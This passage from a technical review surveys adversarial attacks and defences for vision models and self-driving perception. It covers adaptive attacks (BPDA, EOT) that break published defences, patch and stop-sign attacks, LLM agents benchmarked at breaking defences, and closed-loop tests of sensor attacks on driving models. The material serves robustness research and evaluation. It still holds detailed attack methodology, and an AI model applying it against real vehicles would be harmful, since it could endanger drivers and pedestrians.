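For defences that make random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which exposed PNI. Tramèr and colleagues used both BPDA and EOT on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone left the adversarially trained version of ME-Net with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its designers' results. Averaging over 40 draws reduced this to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. The designers had restarted their attack several times, but restarts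 do not help if every step still follows the gradient from a single draw.

An attack also needs a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. One of the thirteen defences gives each class its own scoring network and chooses the class with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, a perturbation that adds 4 to both raises the loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the label the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead increased a chosen wrong class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and tried each wrong class in turn. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

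An unexpected difference in an attack's success rate between loss functions can also reveal that the attack is weak. For another defence, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss but more than 32% of the time with a loss based on raw scores. These rates usually differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code and found that the defence's version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, which the designers said was intentional. The attack's steps therefore became tiny whenever the network was confident. Tramèr and colleagues' own attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

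When gradients are useless, an attacker can query the network repeatedly, changing the image and observing the output each time. Some of these attacks use the network's scores, while others need only its final label. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues cut that accuracy to 0.16% by estimating the overall slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. The designers had used transfer attacks as their black-box test, but even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

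Query-only attacks can also fail when randomness in the defence hides the effect of each change to the input. ME-Net withstood two such attacks in its designers' tests. A tester therefore needs to try several kinds of attack and understand why each one fails.

### AutoAttack and object detectors

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill, so researchers also want a standard test. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

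Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, the setting that had concealed RobustDet's weakness. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss based on the ratio

(correct score − best wrong score)/(highest score − third-highest score)

With raw scores of 8, 5 and 2 and the first class correct, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. If training multiplies all the scores by 100, the ratio is still 0.5, so the inflated scores that made defensive distillation look robust do not affect it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square regions and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the network's scores.

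A defence is much less likely to look falsely robust against AutoAttack than against PGD alone, but AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack. It had already been tested on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. They add that AutoAttack does not apply directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs, because the attacker must then fool the classifier and avoid rejection at the same time.

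AutoAttack cannot be used on object detectors without changes. It takes one list of class scores per image and stops when the top class is wrong. A detector returns many boxes, and an attack may aim to hide a pedestrian, add a car that isn't there or move a box. Each of these goals needs its own loss and definition of success. Confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression also block gradients from the final boxes.

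Testers can still use parts of AutoAttack on detectors and segmentation models. Auto-PGD works with any differentiable loss, and a query-only search can use a detector's confidence scores. But testers have to choose the losses and check that they measure the right failure, as Croce and colleagues did when they designed their three segmentation attacks. A detector's score under an attack labelled "AutoAttack" means little unless the testers report those choices and checks.

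### Can software find the right attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test every defence properly. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this testing language models could do. They gave software agents built on these models the code of 75 defence implementations and asked them to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images for each. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

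Of the 75 implementations, 51 came from real research code and 24 were simplified versions from a course on testing defences. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified versions but only 6 of the real ones, according to the main results (a figure caption gives 9). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real ones (11) but fewer of the simplified ones (13).

The agent worked in four stages, so Carlini and colleagues could see where it failed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It produced working FGSM attacks on 13 and PGD attacks on 11. The agent never found a remedy when a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in an unhelpful direction. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

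Coding agents have improved considerably since early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The benchmark also covers only image classifiers. An agent that breaks a defence produces adversarial images that anyone can check, which makes automation useful even if the agent often fails. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the agent cannot recognise obfuscated gradients.

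### What a certificate proves

Even the best attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it proves that no change within a stated set can alter the output for a particular input. If a classifier has certificates for 35 of 100 correctly labelled signs and the strongest attack leaves 52 correct, its true robust accuracy is between 35% and 52%. Gradient masking cannot inflate the 35%, because the proof covers every allowed change, including those that no attack would find.

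The proof applies only to the set of changes it specifies, so a certificate for pixel changes of up to 2/255 gives no assurance about a sticker. It also guarantees only that the output is stable, not that it is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, as breaking certified defences. The attack makes large but smooth changes beyond the certified limit until the network gives a wrong label that is stable enough to receive a valid certificate.

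### Certified detectors and patches

The usual guarantee against patches covers hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where the objects are. The second network uses small regions of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited part of the evidence. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

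For each certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees either a detection or an alert under any patch within the stated limits. Xiang and Mittal report that clean performance falls by less than 1% on VOC, COCO and the driving dataset KITTI. The system has to run a second network and compare the two outputs. But an alert does not give the missing object's location, and an attacker might use a patch to trigger alerts on purpose and stop a car that brakes at every alert.

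ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims to recover the object itself. It draws a series of vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks each side in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the other side, then it combines the boxes from all the masked images. If a line doesn't touch the patch, one of its two masked images doesn't contain the patch. The detector can still find a certified object in such an image wherever the attacker puts the patch.

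Suppose a stop sign 100 pixels wide has a 30-pixel-wide patch in the middle. Covering everything from the left edge of the image to the right edge of the patch leaves a 35-pixel-wide strip of the sign. ObjectSeeker can certify the sign only if the detector recognises it from strips like this. The same patch on a sign 50 pixels wide would leave only 10 pixels, so small objects are harder to protect. Xiang and colleagues report certified robustness 10 to 40 percentage points higher than in earlier work, with a loss of about 1% on clean images.

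ObjectSeeker's main drawback is that it runs the detector many times on each frame. With 10 vertical and 10 horizontal lines, it processes 40 masked images as well as the original. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and the runs are sequential, a frame takes 0.41 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 5.5 metres. Parallel processing shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Neither system's guarantee covers patches that create false objects, such as a false pedestrian that could make a car brake.

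## Randomised and input-cleaning defences for driving

Some defences keep the trained network unchanged and clean its input by compressing the image, smoothing it or cutting out whatever looks like a patch. Others change the network at random from frame to frame. Both approaches add a step that gives attackers no useful gradient, which makes them prone to gradient masking. When researchers' attacks accounted for this step, JPEG compression, local gradient smoothing and two point-cloud defences lost nearly all their protection. Patch removal and a randomised detector called AdROD did much better in their designers' own adaptive tests, but there are reasons to doubt both results.

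### JPEG compression and local gradient smoothing

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a constant and rounds the result. Rounding removes fine detail, including many faint perturbations, but it also blocks the gradient, as rounding pixel values does.

Patches are much stronger than faint perturbations. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) placed patches near the edges of ImageNet photographs, covering 2% of each image, which reduced a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Light JPEG compression (quality 80) raised accuracy on the patched images only to 18.1%. Very heavy compression (quality 10) raised it to 53.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 60.3%.

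Their own defence, local gradient smoothing (LGS), assumes that a patch has sharper contrasts between neighbouring pixels than the rest of the image. The "gradient" in its name is this contrast, not the gradient of the loss. LGS works as follows:

1. It measures the contrast g at every pixel and scales it to between 0 and 1.
2. It divides the image into overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels and ignores those with an average contrast of 0.1 or less.
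3. In the remaining windows, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − 2.3g, or by 0 if that number is negative.

A pixel with a value of 200 and a contrast of 0.2 is reduced to 108, and any pixel with a contrast above about 0.43 turns black. LGS raised accuracy under the 2% patches to 70.9% and lowered it by less than 5 points on clean images.

Naseer and colleagues also tested LGS with BPDA, treating the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 73.3% of images protected by JPEG but only 18% of those protected by LGS. They concluded that LGS resists BPDA because it suppresses the patch so strongly. However, LGS turns high-contrast pixels black, so treating the image as unchanged is a poor approximation.

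Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, instead computed the gradient through the smoothing formula. The choice of windows has no gradient, but the multiplication does, which was enough to break the defence. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with LGS in place.

| Patch size in pixels | Attack ignores LGS | Attack includes LGS |
|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
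| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so even this was a fairly weak attack. With a gradient for the smoothing step, the attacker could presumably find patterns that mislead the network without sharp contrasts. In *AdROD*, a smooth-textured patch on stop signs succeeded 41.4% of the time with LGS and 37.5% without it, which supports this explanation.

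Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), who proposed the defence *Segment and Complete* (SAC), found the same weakness in object detection. They placed a 100 × 100 patch at a random position in COCO images and measured the AP50 of Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Clean | Attack ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
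| JPEG | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression and local gradients smoothing (LGS) gained more than 20 points when the attack did not account for them, but less than 4 when it used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA was enough to defeat LGS even with the simple approximation.

JPEG compression doesn't always help, even against attackers who don't account for it. In *AdROD*'s tests, SysAdv, the stop-sign attack of Wang and colleagues, succeeded 75.1% of the time with JPEG and 72.8% without it. Liu and colleagues computed each patch for one image and one position, whereas SysAdv optimises a patch over many sizes and backgrounds, which probably also helps the patch work after compression.

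### Finding the patch and blacking it out

SAC, short for Segment and Complete, trains a second network to find patches and removes them before the detector processes the image:

1. A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch.
2. SAC marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5.
3. It compares the marked pixels with squares of several set sizes at every position, and selects each square that matches closely enough.
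4. It blacks out the selected squares and passes the image to the detector.

Step 3 guarantees that SAC covers the whole patch if the marked pixels differ from the true patch by no more than a set fraction of its area. With a fraction of 0.3, for example, the segmentation network can mislabel up to 3,000 pixels for a 100 × 100 patch. But this does not certify robustness, because nothing limits how many pixels an attacker can make the network mislabel.

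The threshold in step 2 blocks the gradient, as a detector's confidence threshold does, so Liu and colleagues computed gradients as if the threshold were not there, much as BPDA does. This adaptive attack lowered AP50 only from 45.0 to 44.0.

Most of this robustness comes from adversarial training. When the segmentation network was trained only on ready-made patches and the completion step was left out, AP50 under the adaptive attack was 18.7, not much above the undefended detector's 14.4. Training the network on patches designed to evade it raised the score to 40.5, and completing the squares added another 3.5 points. Adversarial training may work so much better here than on the detector itself because finding a square of noise is simpler than recognising 80 classes of object.

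A one-point drop could mean that the segmentation network is hard to evade, or that the attack did not get useful gradients through the threshold. Patches not designed to evade SAC give clearer evidence of a weakness. In *AdROD*, four stop-sign attacks had the same success rates with and without SAC, ranging from 37.5% to 85.1%. However, SAC reduced the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%.

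*AdROD* attributes the failures to irregular shapes and realistic textures. Texture probably matters more, because Liu and colleagues found that SAC also coped with circles, ellipses and rectangles of adversarial noise after being trained only on squares. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* concludes that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because they differ from those in the training data. Training existing defences on its more varied set of patches raised their AP50 by about 15 points.

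Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches, where it reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). These are too few to show much about real roads.

### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in many small steps, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. An attacker must average gradients over many random draws (EOT) and pass them back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. If the attacker takes shortcuts with either, the attack may fail and make the defence look robust. PixelDefend, an earlier defence based on a generative model, lost most of its reported accuracy when Athalye and colleagues re-tested it.

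The diffusion model was one of the best defences in the OpenPilot comparison, but the attacks were computed on the undefended model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to locate patches, on images of people wearing patches meant to hide them from the detectors. These patches also targeted the undefended detectors. Average AP50 for people across 11 detectors was 30.7 with no defence, 56.2 with DIFFender, 60.9 with SAC and 71.6 with LGS.

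LGS scored highest of these three, but Chiang and colleagues' attack removes nearly all its protection, so this ranking is a poor guide to how the defences would perform against an adaptive attacker. DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 160 metres in that time.

In the same benchmark, defences with complex or random models were relatively robust to adaptive attacks. Such models may be harder to fool, but their gradients are also the hardest to compute accurately. Without a check that the attack had found the best patches it could, this result only weakly supports diffusion models as a defence.

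### Outlier removal for point clouds

*DUP-Net* (2018) describes a defence that cleans a 3D point cloud before a classifier labels the object. It measures each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for the cloud. A neural network then fills in the cloud with extra points.

If the mean distance is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the limit is 0.072. DUP-Net deletes a point with an average distance of 0.10 and would still delete it after a small movement, so the gradient for that point is zero. *DUP-Net* presents this as an advantage, saying that outlier removal adds robustness because it is non-differentiable, which is a description of obfuscated gradients.

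Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, got around the problem by checking which points survived at each step and computing the gradient through only those points. They tested DUP-Net on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects with coordinates scaled to between −1 and 1. In the table, C&W refers to Carlini and Wagner's attack.

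| Attack | DUP-Net's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| C&W on the classifier alone (original test) | 84.5% |
| C&W on the classifier and the network that adds points | 74.7% |
| C&W on the whole defence | 0.0% |
| PGD, moving each coordinate by at most 0.01 | 5.4% |

The attack on the whole defence needed changes about twice as large as those in the original attack, but Sun and colleagues report that people could hardly see the difference. The PGD result suggests that the original test used the wrong attack as well as the wrong gradient. C&W moves some points far from the object, which makes them easy to delete, whereas PGD moves many points slightly. Sun and colleagues add that the network used to fill in the point cloud is sensitive to such small movements.

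Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, in which each small group of points predicts the centre of the object and the defence ignores any group whose prediction is too far off. Its designers had attacked only the classification loss, which left 5.4% accuracy when points could move by up to 0.05. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 2.2% with an attack that also kept the centre predictions accurate, so that the defence did not discard the altered groups. Another attack reduced accuracy to zero by making the centre predictions inaccurate, so that the defence discarded features it needed.

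### Adversarial training with other pooling operations

Sun and colleagues then tried adversarial training on point-cloud classifiers. These networks must pool the features of about a thousand points, which means combining them in a way that does not depend on the points' order. The table shows results for PointNet, a common classifier, trained with seven PGD steps and tested with 200. The perturbation budget was 0.05, which would be about 11 centimetres for a car 4.5 metres long that filled the whole coordinate range.

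| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum (the default) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorted values) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorted values) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorted values, several layers) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

With median pooling, PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss, so the seven steps used in training produce only weak examples, and a longer attack easily fools the network. With maximum pooling, the attack works, but the gradient for each feature reaches only one point, so the network learns little from the others. Sorting each feature's values across the points and learning a weight for each rank lets every point contribute.

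DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed, passes the sorted values through several layers. With 20 attack steps in training and no random rotation of the objects, it reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 18.5% for maximum pooling. Black-box attacks reduced DeepSym's accuracy less than iterative white-box attacks did, as expected if the gradients are useful to an attacker.

These are real gains, but they come from classifying complete, isolated objects. A car's LiDAR records only the side of an object that faces the sensor, and its detector must find the object among thousands of other points.

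### New detectors for every frame

AdROD makes gradients less useful to an attacker by replacing the detector's weights for every frame. For each new detector, it does the following:

1. It draws a list of random numbers.
2. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns these numbers into small changes to a trained YOLO detector.
3. The same random numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, in a different order for each colour channel.
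4. The new detector, which the hypernetwork has learned to match to this shuffling, processes the image.

The changed weights of a layer are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

where Θ holds the original weights and B and A are two narrow matrices. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, the hypernetwork has to produce only 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536, because each matrix is 4 numbers wide. This reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million weights to about 10 million. The training used only clean images.

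Both kinds of randomness are necessary. In a test that kept every box found by any of ten detectors, the SysAdv attack succeeded 61.3% of the time with new weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten new detectors on every frame. It keeps the confident boxes and the ten low-confidence boxes on which the detectors disagree most, since disagreement may mean a patch has fooled only some of them. It then adds the original detector's boxes. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a Kalman-filter tracker. It starts generating new detectors when a tracked object vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames.

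The table compares AdROD-I with the cleaning defences. As in the earlier comparison with adversarial training, all patches target the undefended detector.

| | Undefended | JPEG | LGS | SAC | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on stop signs, SysAdv (%) | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Success on people, rectangular patch (%) | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 17.2 |
| Success on traffic lights, small patch (%) | 44.3 | 42.4 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
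| Success on cars, fixed position (%) | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 24.7 |
| Clean AP50 on COCO | 56.2 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Processing time, relative to undefended | 1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

AdROD-I protects much more evenly than the others and loses only 2.1 points on clean images, but it is slow. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small on-board computer, it processed 5.4 frames per second, so a car at 30 mph would travel 2.5 metres between frames. AdROD-II ran about as fast as the undefended detector when not under attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

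Outdoors, a printed SysAdv patch hid a stop sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach from 20 metres, it succeeded 2.5% of the time against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. The defences did worse in a third-party vehicle security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded 75.9% of the time against the undefended detector, 31.0% against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II.

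*AdROD* also reports stopping tests in the CARLA simulator at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to brake after detecting the patched stop sign in at least three frames within a short period. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. AdROD-I missed none, and AdROD-II missed stops only at 40 km/h, and rarely. The main tests assumed 20 frames per second, far more than AdROD-I managed on the Jetson, but AdROD-I still missed no stops at 5 frames per second.

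AdROD-II cannot help if the patch hides the sign from the start, because there is no track to lose. An attacker might also try to make the box shrink gradually before it disappears, since the tracker treats this as normal. Neither mode addresses attacks that create false objects.

### Adaptive attacks on AdROD

An attacker cannot know the random numbers for the next frame, but can optimise a patch against other detectors generated in the same way. *AdROD* tested this by averaging the attack's loss over the original detector and either 2 or 10 surrogate detectors, a form of EOT. The attacker always knew the original detector, and in some cases also had weights from earlier frames or the hypernetwork.

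| Success rate on stop signs (%) | Undefended, 2 surrogates | Undefended, 10 surrogates | AdROD-I, 2 surrogates | AdROD-I, 10 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has earlier weights | 62.5 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| Attacker has the hypernetwork | 62.1 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 15.3 |
| Attacker has both | 62.8 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 16.9 |

The highest success rate against AdROD-I was 25.7%, about 6 points above the 19.5% for a patch made on the original detector alone. *AdROD* concludes that the defence remains robust to adaptive attackers. It suggests that success was lower with 10 surrogates because the optimisation is harder when one patch has to hide the sign from more detectors at once.

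This explains some of the fall against the undefended detector. If all the detectors count equally, the original one contributes a third of the loss with 2 surrogates but only an eleventh with 10. But success against AdROD-I also fell in all three cases, to below the 19.5% achieved by the patch that ignored the defence, which an attacker with full knowledge could have used instead. It should have risen or at least stayed the same, because averaging over more surrogates gives a better estimate of how a patch will do against new random detectors.

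A white-box attack that does less damage than a transfer attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Here, the white-box attack most likely stopped or got stuck before it found the best patch. If so, the 25.7% may be well below what a better attack would achieve, and AdROD's true strength is still unknown. This is an inference from the published success rates, not a conclusion of *AdROD*.

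A second adaptive attack tried to make the surrogate detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would be less likely to keep the hidden sign's box. It did worse than the first attack at every setting. *AdROD* suggests that hiding the sign and making the detectors agree are conflicting aims. But this attack used the same optimisation procedure with two surrogates, so the same doubt applies.

It's also possible that the generated detectors differ so much that no single patch can fool most of them. To find out, a tester could start from the patch that succeeds 19.5% of the time and run the attack with 10 surrogates until its success rate on new random detectors stops rising. The tester could also check the attack by enlarging the patch until it covers the whole sign, because success should then approach 100%.

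## From a benchmark score to a moving vehicle

AP50, mIoU and attack success rates average over separate images, but a car acts on a sequence of them. Whether an attack makes it run a stop sign depends on how many misses occur in a row, how far away the sign is when they occur, how fast the car is moving and how long its software keeps a detected sign in memory. Results from tests on simulated and production cars have often contradicted the per-frame scores, and attacks sometimes worked better than those scores suggested. Hardly any of these tests used a hardened model, and the main rules and standards set no pass mark for such a model.

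### Same score, different outcome

A car at 35 mph with a camera that records 20 frames per second travels 0.78 metres between frames. It needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking, so its tracker must be tracking the stop sign when the car is 20 metres away. The tracker opens a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, as in Apollo. Six misses take 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 4.7 metres.

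Suppose the car is already tracking the sign at 40 metres. It records 26 more frames before the 20-metre mark, and an attack hides the sign in 13 of them, a success rate of 50%:

- If every second frame is a miss, the tracker never loses the sign and the car stops.
- If the 13 misses come first, the tracker deletes the sign but finds it again four frames later, and the car stops.
- If the 13 misses come last, the tracker deletes the sign at about 25 metres, and the car passes the 20-metre mark without braking.

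If each frame were an independent coin toss, the track would be missing at the 20-metre mark in about 12% of approaches. That figure does not match any of the three cases. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look almost the same and the detector repeats its mistake, so treating frames as independent usually underestimates how often long runs of misses occur.

### Stop-sign attacks on a simulated car

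Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this with published stop-sign attacks in a 2023 study. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres, measured how often four detectors found the signs in each of nine distance bands, and used these rates in a simulation of a car. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

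The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is the success rate of RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, against YOLOv2. YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, but every miss at those distances counted as a success for the attack. Averaged over the same nine bands, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points.

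The team then built SysAdv, which concentrates the attack on the distances at which the car still has to decide whether to brake. In the table, FTE is another published stop-sign attack, and the dashes mark speeds the team left out because the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, SysAdv | Violations with SysAdv, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
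|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10% needed a further change to the pattern. An attack that hid the sign in 62% of frames made the car miss every stop at 35 mph, while one that hid it in 71% of frames caused no violations.

The zero violation rate for the original attacks also depends on how hard the car brakes. The braking distances in the main test match a deceleration of 6 m/s², which the study treats as the vehicle's maximum. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop, and violations occurred in 20% to 50% of runs with the original FTE attack, depending on the tracker's settings. The attack may not have caused all of these violations, because YOLOv5 found an unaltered sign in only 52% of frames at 30 to 35 metres. The study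 gives no violation rate for the unaltered sign under gentle braking.

The zero result does not hold for other objects either. An earlier attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The comparison does not include a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band, as if frames were independent, so it probably produced fewer long runs of misses than a real camera would. The results are also limited to white-box attacks on research models.

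### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on cars sold in the United States. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, each from a leading brand. Because the cars' software is secret, the team generated the attacks using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on them transferring to the cars. They printed the attacks for stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove each car past each sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have.

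Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. One of the two used RP2, which had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. FTE, whose designers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle, failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

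An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed consistent success against one commercial car under real driving conditions. The two results are compatible, because success against one car is weak evidence of success against another. The later study found that an attack that worked on one sign could fail on another, even in the same car.

The 28 failures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Three failures in a row cannot rule out a success rate as high as 63%. The team tested on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine, driving at 5 mph, so each car had about 22 seconds to detect a sign over a distance of 50 metres. At 30 mph it would have had less than 4 seconds. They also tested only attacks that hide signs. They estimate that the results cover a third of American cars with sign recognition, but that figure counts the total sales of five brands,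 and they tested only one model from each of four.

### How a car's memory of signs changes the result

Looking for an explanation, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

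With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach, while a false sign needs to appear only once. The team divided the approach into m segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If f₁ to f_m are the attack's success rates in the segments, the chances of success at the level of the whole system are

hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

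creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five segments, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the false-sign attack 97%. The team applied the formulas to published attacks on research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. SIB is one of the three attacks used on the cars, and its designers also published a version that creates false signs.

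| Attack | Average success per frame | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| FTE, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| SIB, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| SIB, hiding, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| SIB, false sign, transfer | – | 64.2% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the segments are independent, an assumption that is also misleading for single frames. A pattern that fools a detector at 30 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 25. If so, the true rates would be higher than the calculated rates for hiding attacks and lower for false signs.

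Memory does not explain the results on individual cars either. The car without memory resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitute models could matter just as much.

### What this means for hardened models

A hardened detector that still fails in most attacked frames could prevent most violations, because a car with memory does not have to detect the sign in every frame. Suppose the car has four segments in which to detect a stop sign, and hardening lowers a hiding attack's success rate from 90% to 60% in each. By the product formula, the attack's overall success rate falls from 66% to 13%.

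False signs are harder to defend against because the attack succeeds if the defence fails on even one segment. Lowering their success rate from 30% to 10% per segment reduces the overall rate only from 76% to 34%. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out the same asymmetry for defences in general. This asymmetry is a reason to report the two kinds of error separately, which a single AP50 score does not do.

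Adversarial training also made Li and colleagues' detector worse at finding small objects, even in clean images. Distant signs look small, so a hardened car might recognise ordinary signs later than an undefended one. This delay matters most when the car brakes gently and has to detect the sign by the time it is 36 metres away. Whether the added robustness is worth the delay depends on how often attacks occur and whether a map or another sensor supplies the missing information.

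The 28 failures do not show that production cars need no hardening, because the attackers did not know the models and two attacks still worked perfectly. Wang, Luo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers should measure how existing defences change the outcome for the whole system before designing new ones. Few have done so, though the exceptions include AdROD's simulated stops and MA²T's drives in CARLA.

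### End-to-end models in closed loop

Closed-loop tests matter most for end-to-end models, which have no separate detector to score. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two published models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in CARLA. Neither model had a defence against the attacks, which disturbed the cameras but not LiDAR or the other sensors. The team simulated blur from sound waves acting on the image stabiliser and coloured strips from electromagnetic interference. They also used a digital attack that adds ghost objects within a perturbation budget of 4 or 8. None of the attacks used the driving models' weights or outputs.

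The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

| Driving score | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 74.2 |
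| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4, every frame | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4, every 4th frame | 1.1 | 70 |
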